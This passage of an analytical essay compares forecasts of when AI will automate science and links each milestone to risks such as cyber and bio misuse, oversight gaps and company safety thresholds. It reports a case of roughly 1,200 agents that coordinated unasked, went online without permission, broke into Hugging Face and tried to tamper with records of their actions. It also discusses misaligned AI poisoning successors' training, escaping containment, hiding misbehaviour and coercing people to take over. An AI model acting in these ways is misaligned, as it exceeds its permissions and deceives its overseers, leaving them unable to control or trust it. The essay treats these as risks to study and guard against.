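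Both groups' answers can be consistent, because AI needs to succeed only once to make a single discovery, and it can do so without automating even that field. The public was nearly eight times as likely to expect the discovery as to expect the automation of their own work, while Anthropic's staff were less than twice as likely. This difference could mean that the staff believe more strongly in a general AI ability. But many of them write software or do AI research, which AI may take over early even without that ability, so the comparison is only suggestive.

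### The same forecaster under different definitions

The effect of the definition is clearest when one person forecasts several milestones. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applies adequacy, parity and supremacy to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. She expects AI research to reach adequacy, when AI alone could make some progress, within a couple of years. It might then take another couple of years to reach parity, when losing the AI would hurt research more than losing the people. She expects supremacy, when people would only get in the way, within a year after that.

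AI production comes later, but she doesn't expect a long delay. She thinks AIs produced by automated AI research would probably need orders of magnitude less data to learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and controlling robots. After that, the main job would be to deploy AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to operate.

Greenblatt quotes Cotra's median for parity in AI research as early 2030 and her median for parity in AI production as mid-2032. Cotra warns that when a forecast date is only a few years away, changing the definition can easily double or triple the wait. Her own forecasts fit this, with adequacy in AI research perhaps two years from the spring of 2026, parity almost four, and parity in AI production a little over six.

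Greenblatt gives his own medians for similar milestones. His version of parity compares firing all the humans with going back to the AI of 2020.

- **Parity in AI research** at the leading company: early 2031. The people in question are everyone who can program or has done research in machine learning.
- **AI that beats top experts:** about mid-2034, since he puts its median around 3.5 years after the one for AI research. He intends this to mean that an employer would prefer the AI to the best human expert in any reasonably important area of research, leaving aside physical work.
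- **Parity across the AI supply chain and in war:** late 2034. This covers mining, construction, manufacturing and logistics, research on energy, materials, biotechnology and robots, and the strategy and tactics needed to win a war. It requires factories that can run without people.

The milestone for top experts is close to the every-field rule with laboratory work and fieldwork left out. The supply-chain milestone includes physical work, but its parity test covers a bundle of activities as a whole, so AI could pass while people were still better at some of them.

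Cotra's and Greenblatt's forecasts for parity in AI research are about a year apart, but each forecaster's date moves by more than two years when the milestone widens to include the supply chain. In this case, the choice of fields affects the date more than the choice of forecaster.

Small changes to the bar within one field change the forecast less. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and perhaps 26% if the bar is instead that losing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%.

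Forecasters who share a definition can still disagree about the date. Cotra and Lee both forecast "self-sufficient AI", Cotra's milestone of an AI population that could keep going without people. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

They also discuss a weaker milestone, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do physical work under an AI's direction. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, though he expects it would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra suggests a thousand. He and Cotra are 40 years apart on the strict version of the milestone. Most of their disagreement is about robots, manufacturing and the practical know-how that workers never write down.

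The forecast date also depends on whether the definition requires AI to do the work or only to be able to do it. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than 3 years after AGI arrives, and a 50% chance that this will take less than 10 years. Personal computers, by comparison, took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs.

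Alexander's "does" milestone requires fewer jobs than his "can do" milestone but comes much later. In research, the gap between the two milestones would probably be much shorter for mathematics than for medicine.

#### Why medians do not subtract

Greenblatt's median forecast is early 2031 for AI reaching parity in AI research and mid-2034 for AI beating top experts. He warns against reading the three and a half years between these dates as his prediction of the time between the two events. If AI reaches parity before 2035, his median for that time is only about 1.75 years.

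Subtracting the median date for one milestone from the median date for a later one can overstate the typical delay between them, because forecasts of this kind have a long tail of late dates. Suppose the first milestone has a median wait of 5 years, the second follows after a further delay with a median of 5 years, and each wait, until it ends, has the same chance of ending in any year. The median date for the second milestone is then about 12.1 years away, not 10, because either wait might be very long. Subtracting the medians gives 7.1 years, although the median delay is 5.

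Greenblatt also thinks that if AI research reaches parity early, later progress will probably be fast too, so he would expect an even shorter wait if parity came in mid-2028.

Published medians therefore exaggerate how long people would have to respond between one milestone and the next. Estimating that time requires asking forecasters for the delay itself. The same effect means that adding Alexander's ten years to 2034 gives a date, 2044, that is probably too early for his median, since both of his estimates have long tails.

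### Gaps that come from the wording

Some gaps between forecasts can't reflect beliefs about AI, because when one milestone implies another, the implied milestone can't come later. Automating every field implies automating most fields, so nobody can consistently forecast a later date for most fields than for every field.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when they expect two milestones. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" comes when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what machines could do, not whether employers use them. Occupations consist of tasks, so an AI that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation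 of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers' forecasts put it later.

Survey forecasts put the automation of every task decades before the automation of every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, gives a 50% chance of AI doing every task by 2047, but a 50% chance for every occupation only by 2116. In the most recent results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026), those dates are 2042 and 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

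| Year of survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the first date in the table, perhaps because of rounding. The gap is much smaller for early dates. In the 2023 survey, the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 for every task and by 2037 for every occupation.

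AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so the gap between the dates doesn't mean that any one researcher gave contradictory answers. But the groups came from the same population and would have given similar dates if they had answered the same question. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and questions may explain part of it.

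In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz described what the 2023 answers would mean if taken literally. AI would be able to do everything better than people, including AI research, yet for two generations the world would somehow stay normal and there would still be some occupations AI could not do. He suspected that the respondents were choosing not to think too hard about this.

One possible explanation is that people think of typical tasks when asked about tasks, but look for the hardest occupation, such as judge or nursery teacher, when asked about every occupation. They may also imagine employers, customers and laws when they think about occupations, even though the question is only about ability. If so, people might well give later dates for "all fields of science" than for "all scientific tasks", although the two milestones are nearly the same.

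The form of the question also matters. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of happening, such as 50%, and others for the chance that it happens by a given year. Someone with a settled opinion would give consistent answers to both questions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites the "huge framing effects" in the 2023 survey as a reason not to rely on expert surveys.

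Turning the answers into one curve requires further choices. Each respondent gave only three pairs of a year and a probability (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*), so an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. If someone's three answers end at a 40% chance by 2073, the fitted curve alone determines when their forecast reaches 50%.

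Adamczewski's reanalysis merges the task and occupation questions into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Merging is reasonable if both questions are imperfect measures of the same belief. But the result depends heavily on the wording, since the task question alone gives a 50% chance by 2047 and the merged forecast gives about 20%.

This kind of logical test can also be applied to one person's forecasts. Parity in AI production implies adequacy, which is close to self-sufficiency, so Cotra's median for self-sufficient AI should be no later than mid-2032. In her conversation with Lee, however, she gave it a 50% chance within ten years. She may have been rounding, or may have changed her mind between the two forecasts, but a gap of a few years could also come from how the question was asked.

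A better survey would ask each respondent to give a date for every field, then apply the four rules to the answers. It would also need to ask how the dates are related, for example how much sooner the respondent would expect AI to pass in medicine if it had passed in AI research by 2030. Nobody appears to have run such a survey for fields of science.

### Published dates side by side

People arguing about when AI will automate science often cite three other sets of forecasts, none of which is about science as a whole.

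The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasts the arrival of the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This definition requires AI to be as useful as the human engineers in one part of AI research. In the group's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

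In July 2026, volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus predicted "weakly general AI" by August 2028 (about 1,800 forecasters) and the "first general AI system" by October 2032 (about 1,900). Both questions require one system to pass a short list of tests. AI could pass either set of tests without automating any field of research, or automate several fields with specialised systems that would fail the tests.

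*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, based on a survey in April and May 2026. The experts include AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others, while the superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting events. The survey defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

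These two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes them earlier than they would otherwise be. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and the experts' median without the assumption would be some years later. This calculation is rough because it treats the panel's medians as one person's opinion.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Median date | Closest rule |
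|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | Single field, software engineering only |
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus | August 2028 | None |
| Parity in AI research | Cotra | Early 2030 | Single field |
| Parity in AI research | Greenblatt | Early 2031 | Single field |
| Parity in AI production | Cotra | Mid-2032 | Single field, the AI supply chain |
| First general AI system | Metaculus | October 2032 | None |
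| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander | 2034 | Like the majority rule, but for jobs and at 90% |
| AI that beats top experts | Greenblatt | About mid-2034 | Every field, without physical work |
| Parity in the AI supply chain and war | Greenblatt | Late 2034 | Many fields, tested as one |
| Every task | AI researchers, 2024 | 2042 | Every field, and all other work |
| AGI, if before 2100 | Superforecasters; experts | 2047; 2050 | Every occupation, without physical work |
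| Every occupation | AI researchers, 2024 | 2098 | Every field, and all other work |

The dates mostly get later as the milestones get broader, but the definition has less effect than the table suggests. People who work on AI timelines full time supply most of the early dates, and large panels supply the late ones. Greenblatt's milestone requires AI to beat the best expert, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, though it covers fewer occupations. His date is still 13 years earlier than the superforecasters', mainly because they have different opinions about AI.

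Nobody in the table applies a majority rule or a value-weighted rule to fields of research, so a forecaster who prefers either has to estimate a date, probably between the single-field dates and the every-field ones.

The AI researchers answered in December 2024, so their forecasts were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Only 10% of the 19,874 people it invited responded. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found people to invite.

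In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared different groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

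This is a good reason to make the late dates earlier, but it applies more to some fields than to others. An 18-month record mostly tests forecasts about things that are easy to measure soon, and among those, mathematics and coding have progressed fastest. Someone who underestimated progress in these fields might still be right about laboratory robots or clinical trials. Correcting for the record would therefore move the single-field dates earlier with more confidence than the every-field dates, and the gap between them might grow.

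Policy could have the opposite effect. Greenblatt says his forecasts mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI development, and he made them before OpenAI's pauses and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Restrictions on AI research would delay the single-field milestone first. They would delay the automation of chemistry and medicine only to the extent that those fields needed better AI, and a field that could already use existing models might be delayed very little.

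## What each milestone would signal about risk

People who want to restrict AI research or prepare for its effects need warning before AI becomes dangerous. A science-automation milestone could be a convenient warning, but only if AI reaches it before the danger arrives. Whether it does depends as much on the danger as on how the milestone is defined, because an AI needs very different abilities to help someone make a virus than to survive without people.

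### Why harm may come sooner than benefit

Charles Jones, whose work on weak links supplies much of the case for the every-field rule, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm. AI has to take over the great majority of weak links before the economy grows much faster, but someone who wants to do damage has to break only one. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because record cold had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle.

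The formula for output in Jones and Tonetti's model shows how lopsided this is. Suppose that a group of tasks makes up a share s of total costs, and that sabotage cuts the amount completed to a fraction q of the usual level. Then

(new output ÷ old output)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1 − s + s × q^((σ−1)/σ)

The table applies this to software, which is about 2% of US output.

| What happens to software | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.3 |
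|---|---|---|
| It becomes infinitely plentiful | 2% higher | 0.9% higher |
| Half of it stops working | 2% lower | 3% lower |
| 90% stops working | 15% lower | 51% lower |
| 99% stops working | 66% lower | 95% lower |

These losses last only as long as the damage does. If 90% of software failed for a week, the loss would be about 0.3% of a year's output at σ = 0.5 and 1% at σ = 0.3. The formula also leaves out backups and workarounds. Jones's argument is therefore strongest for damage that nobody can repair quickly.

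In a summary of a talk on the model, Princeton suggests that because weak links may delay explosive growth by 75 years, humanity may have time to deal with inequality and even AI's existential risks. That is plausible for problems that come with a fully automated economy, such as how to share its income. But hackers could get superhuman help from AI long before the economy is fully automated.

Jones's later argument implies that a milestone chosen for its effect on growth wouldn't warn of misuse by a single bad actor. He once linked risk more closely to growth. In *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, he said that a world where AI raises growth a lot may also be one where the existential risks are real. On that view alone, the same milestone would also be a warning of risk.

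#### Cyber attacks

In the podcast episode *Our AI Future*, Jones lists hacking the electric grid or the financial system as scenarios to worry about. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, examines the first scenario and estimates that doing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far.

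The analysis covered two ways to attack a power grid: physically damaging critical equipment, and setting off a cascade of failures and then keeping the power off. Neither had a single technical bottleneck that AI could remove. The main obstacle was coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets.

Attackers also have weak links, which Jones's argument leaves out. An AI that is superhuman at finding software flaws speeds up only part of such an attack. The researchers think a $10 billion attack would be qualitatively easier, though, so the argument holds better for moderate harm than for catastrophe.

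The difficulty of coordinating an attack may not protect the grid for long. In the Hugging Face incident, as Chan, Winter and colleagues describe it, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cyber tests in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Attacking one company's computers is far easier than shutting down hundreds of pieces of physical equipment, but these agents coordinated without being asked to.

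In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity. That is the top level in its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High", the level below. At the time, a generous judge would have said that AI met the bar for automation in mathematics and perhaps in computing, so only a definition based on one of those fields alone could have given a warning.

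#### A virology laboratory

Jones's other example is an attack on a virology laboratory. A hacker might expose dangerous research or disable safety systems, but would be limited to the pathogens already there. In his slides, Jones describes a worse case, in which a person uses AI to design a virus that is more lethal than Ebola and causes no symptoms for three months. He suggests that nuclear weapons have been manageable because they are rare, and would not be if everyone had one.

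Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses copy themselves and spread on their own, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to recipients one at a time. If infections double every week, they grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks. Even if AI cut the time to design a vaccine from a year to a day, factories and clinics would still have to make and deliver the doses in those ten weeks.

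The attacker still has to do laboratory work, and in the trial with mid-2025 models, AI didn't measurably help novices do it. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), bases its thresholds on how much a model adds to what people can do. One threshold covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known kinds of weapon. A higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred relevant specialists.

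Neither threshold resembles a bar for automating a field. Adequacy, the lowest of Cotra's levels, requires AI to make progress in virology without people, but a terrorist group has people whom AI could help. AI could therefore help cause a pandemic while still far from adequacy in virology. By the time AI had automated the field, it might also be much better at detecting outbreaks and designing treatments, so the risk could even be lower.

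For misuse, the important date is when AI first becomes good enough at any one of a few dangerous tasks. A forecaster who wanted a warning would need a short list of those tasks and a separate test for each.

### What faster AI research would put at risk

Chan, Winter and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI research, because automating it might set off a software-driven intelligence explosion. They describe three ways this would increase the danger.

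**Abilities could advance faster than society can respond.** Biological and cyber attacks, job losses and loss of control over AI would all come sooner, leaving less time to adapt or to agree not to develop a technology. Some defences would also speed up. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both work mainly with software, so defenders might keep pace, although organisations are often slow to install fixes. Defences that depend on factories, trials or legislation would fall behind.

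The order in which AI gains abilities also affects risk. In their earlier paper, Chan, Padarath and colleagues give the example of AI that can predict when and how an attack will happen. If this is easier to automate than helping to build weapons, faster AI research could make people safer. But safety research may be harder to speed up than other AI research because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

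**People could lose oversight of AI.** As staff hand over more of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the knowledge needed to recognise them. A misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with its developers', could "poison" the training of its successors or escape the environment meant to contain it. Chan, Winter and colleagues think that in the extreme case the outcome could be human extinction.

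**Checks on power could fail.** Courts, rival companies and other states can't restrain an actor that can vastly out-think and outperform them. A state with a small lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. In the longer run, a government that had automated its key functions would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize power.

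These dangers begin at different times. Oversight weakens gradually as staff delegate more, so much of the damage could happen before AI research reaches parity. Chan, Padarath and colleagues measure this by an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. AI agents widen the gap by producing more code and decisions than people can review. They could also narrow it, because they leave detailed logs and an employer can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable for human staff. The gap could therefore be larger at a company where AI does a third of the work than at one where it does nearly all of it.

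Automating AI research alone would be a better signal of faster progress than the broader milestones, although progress can speed up well before AI research is automated, as it has at Anthropic. The effect on the balance of power depends on how far ahead the leader is. If three rival companies automated AI research in the same month, the risk of one of them dominating would be smaller than if one company did it secretly a year before the others.

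Chan, Winter and colleagues also list reasons why the effects may be milder:

- AI may become superhuman in only a few areas at first, which would give society more time to respond.
- New technology would still have to wait for experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulators.
- AI could speed up safety research and help institutions to respond.
- Rivals may catch up quickly, which would preserve checks on power, and some new abilities may favour defence.

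The need for experiments and materials is a good reason to expect a delay before new weapons, but it offers little protection against attacks that use only software. Rivals catching up also adds risk, because the more groups have a dangerous model, the more likely one of them is to misuse it.

#### What they want governments to do

Their proposals would apply before any milestone is reached. They want AI companies to report standard measures of automation and the pace of progress to governments and auditors, and they suggest placing independent inspectors inside some companies, as US regulators do at nuclear plants. These steps would also make the single-field milestone easier to judge, since outsiders could see more of the evidence.

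Governments should also prepare ways to slow the work down, such as limits on how far AI's abilities may rise in a given period, or the means to pause particular projects in data centres. Other suggestions include isolated networks for risky tests, international agreements to report early warning signs, and emergency plans for job losses or a loss of control. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to build, so Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that work on many of them has to start now.

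### AI that could do without people

Cotra's milestone is self-sufficient AI, which could keep copying itself indefinitely with no humans left. Cotra ties it to the risk that misaligned AIs might kill everyone, because AIs that did so before they were self-sufficient would soon stop running too.

The requirements for AI self-sufficiency are mostly industrial. AIs would have to run robots that repair power stations, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build data centres. They might also have to protect themselves against events such as geomagnetic storms. As they grew, they would need new science to get round shortages of energy and materials. But they would have no use for cancer research or the history of art, so they could become self-sufficient while many fields still depended on people. The every-field milestone could also come first, if AI did all the world's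 research while people still ran the mines.

Timothy Lee doubts that any of this is near. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, his objections are mainly about bodies:

- **Hands:** human hands have a great many touch sensors and can grip an object without crushing it, and he doesn't think current robots come close.
- **Repair:** a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth using, while a human body can work for decades.
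- **Scale:** even after someone builds a good prototype, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to make 100 million to a billion cheap, reliable robots.
- **Unwritten knowledge:** if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories.
- **The last 1%:** a mine in Chile may need a person for only a few tasks, but somebody has to be at that mine to do them.

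Cotra replies that robots' brains are probably a bigger limitation than their bodies. She also expects companies to train AI on the unwritten knowledge of chip workers, because chip factories can't keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. AIs might also skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This route is the most speculative, and Lee thinks it might take decades.

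Lee's case is strong on timing, particularly about repairs and scattered tasks, but it applies only to dangers that require AI to do without people altogether. He thinks an AI could run a whole society much sooner by directing people through earpieces. That AI would already have taken control, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

Cotra also argues that AIs could take over while they still depended on people for physical work, by manipulating or coercing them. She would therefore like to track how many people the AI population needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If the number fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing helpers might be enough for a takeover. Although she proposed the self-sufficiency milestone, she warns against waiting for it before putting safeguards in place, because a takeover could come earlier.

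### The thresholds that companies use

AI companies have had to choose milestones for their safety policies. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, the company tests only AI research, because it suits current systems, is easier to assess, and could speed up all the other threats.

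In the version that took effect in July 2026, either of two conditions is enough to meet the threshold:

1. Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
2. AI progress is twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause and that progress will keep accelerating.

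In February, the policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic revised this wording in April because it could mean either doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. The company estimates that researchers would have to become around 40 times as productive to double the pace. The current text refers to the pace of progress. If computing power and better algorithms would normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective.

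The doubling that METR measured at Anthropic might not meet this threshold, because the policy compares progress with the company's fastest sustained pace, and METR's baseline may have been unusually slow. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written news item that cites the Financial Times, Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, ahead of its stock-market listing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

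OpenAI's framework treats self-improvement as a risk because it could make AI harder for people to control. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. Evidence for that could be an AI researcher better than any human, or several months in which new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. A company that doubled its pace might therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's highest one.

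Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted when the 2025 version came out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical abilities. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development, and reviews by outside experts. It no longer promises to pause on its own if its safeguards fall short, reasoning that if one company paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes critics of this change.

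#### What a policy tied to each rule would miss

| The policy takes effect when AI has automated | It would probably be too late for | Another weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every field | Misuse, loss of oversight and seizures of power | A harmless field could delay it for decades |
| Most fields | Misuse of AI in dangerous fields that come early | Virology counts for no more than any other field |
| Fields with half the value of research | Misuse of AI in dangerous fields that receive little money | The weights reflect benefits, not possible harm |
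| AI research | Misuse of models that still need human researchers | Outsiders can see little of the evidence |
| AI production | Everything except extinction caused by AIs acting alone | Robots may delay it long after AI is dangerous |

The value-weighted rule would give smallpox research almost no marginal weight, though few fields could do more harm. A government could weight fields by potential damage instead, but that would be a new rule, and its weights would be even harder to estimate.

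Tying a policy to AI research alone also misses sabotage by AI that people already trust. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this, which depends on how much people rely on a system, what it has access to, and whether it could plausibly deceive them. A system could meet this threshold even if no field had been automated. Anthropic expects the problem to appear first inside AI companies, where a model might influence the training and safety testing of its successors.

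A model's abilities determine only part of the risk. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger also depends heavily on what developers do, including how carefully they train a model, how they test its safeguards, and whether they are willing to hold it back. Two companies that both automate AI research could therefore pose very different risks.

### The case against early triggers

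If danger can come before every milestone, there is reason to act at the first sign of it, but early signs are often wrong. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up varies so much with the method that a policy triggered by a doubling might start too soon or too late. Even a correct estimate needn't mean immediate danger. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methods in Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

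Acting early also has drawbacks. Chan, Winter and colleagues mention that it could delay progress and that a government could use its powers to slow every company except one it favours. Hasty rules may be too broad or impossible to enforce. The GovAI researchers argue that the $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for expensive precautions, partly because AI that let unskilled people carry it out would probably already pose more serious risks elsewhere. They think a $10 billion attack might be a more useful threshold.

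In his slides, Jones values avoiding a death at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending about 5% of output a year to avoid it would be justified. He also estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of 0.3%.

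By the same method, a precaution that costs 1% of a year's output, or about $900 per person, pays for itself if it lowers the risk of death by about 1 in 11,000. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, the precaution has to lower the risk by about 0.9 percentage points when the alarm is real. The precaution can therefore be worth its cost even if most alarms are false, as long as it works. Jones acknowledges that his simple calculation leaves out how effective the spending would be, and nobody knows how much a pause or an extra safety team reduces the risk.

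The calculation also applies to the benefits of AI. The Conversable Economist post suggests that better health could matter more to people than faster growth. About 1% of Americans die each year, and if AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would cost about $10,000 per person, or 11 times the direct cost of the precaution. This estimate is probably too high, because many of the people saved would be near the end of their lives, and because clinical trials would delay the treatments even without a pause in AI research. Even so, pausing too early could lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

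If the alarm is false, reporting requirements do little harm, while a pause in AI research could do a great deal. Anthropic's policy allows for adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. A government could similarly require reports and outside inspections while AI is still assisting researchers, and limit the pace of development only on stronger evidence.
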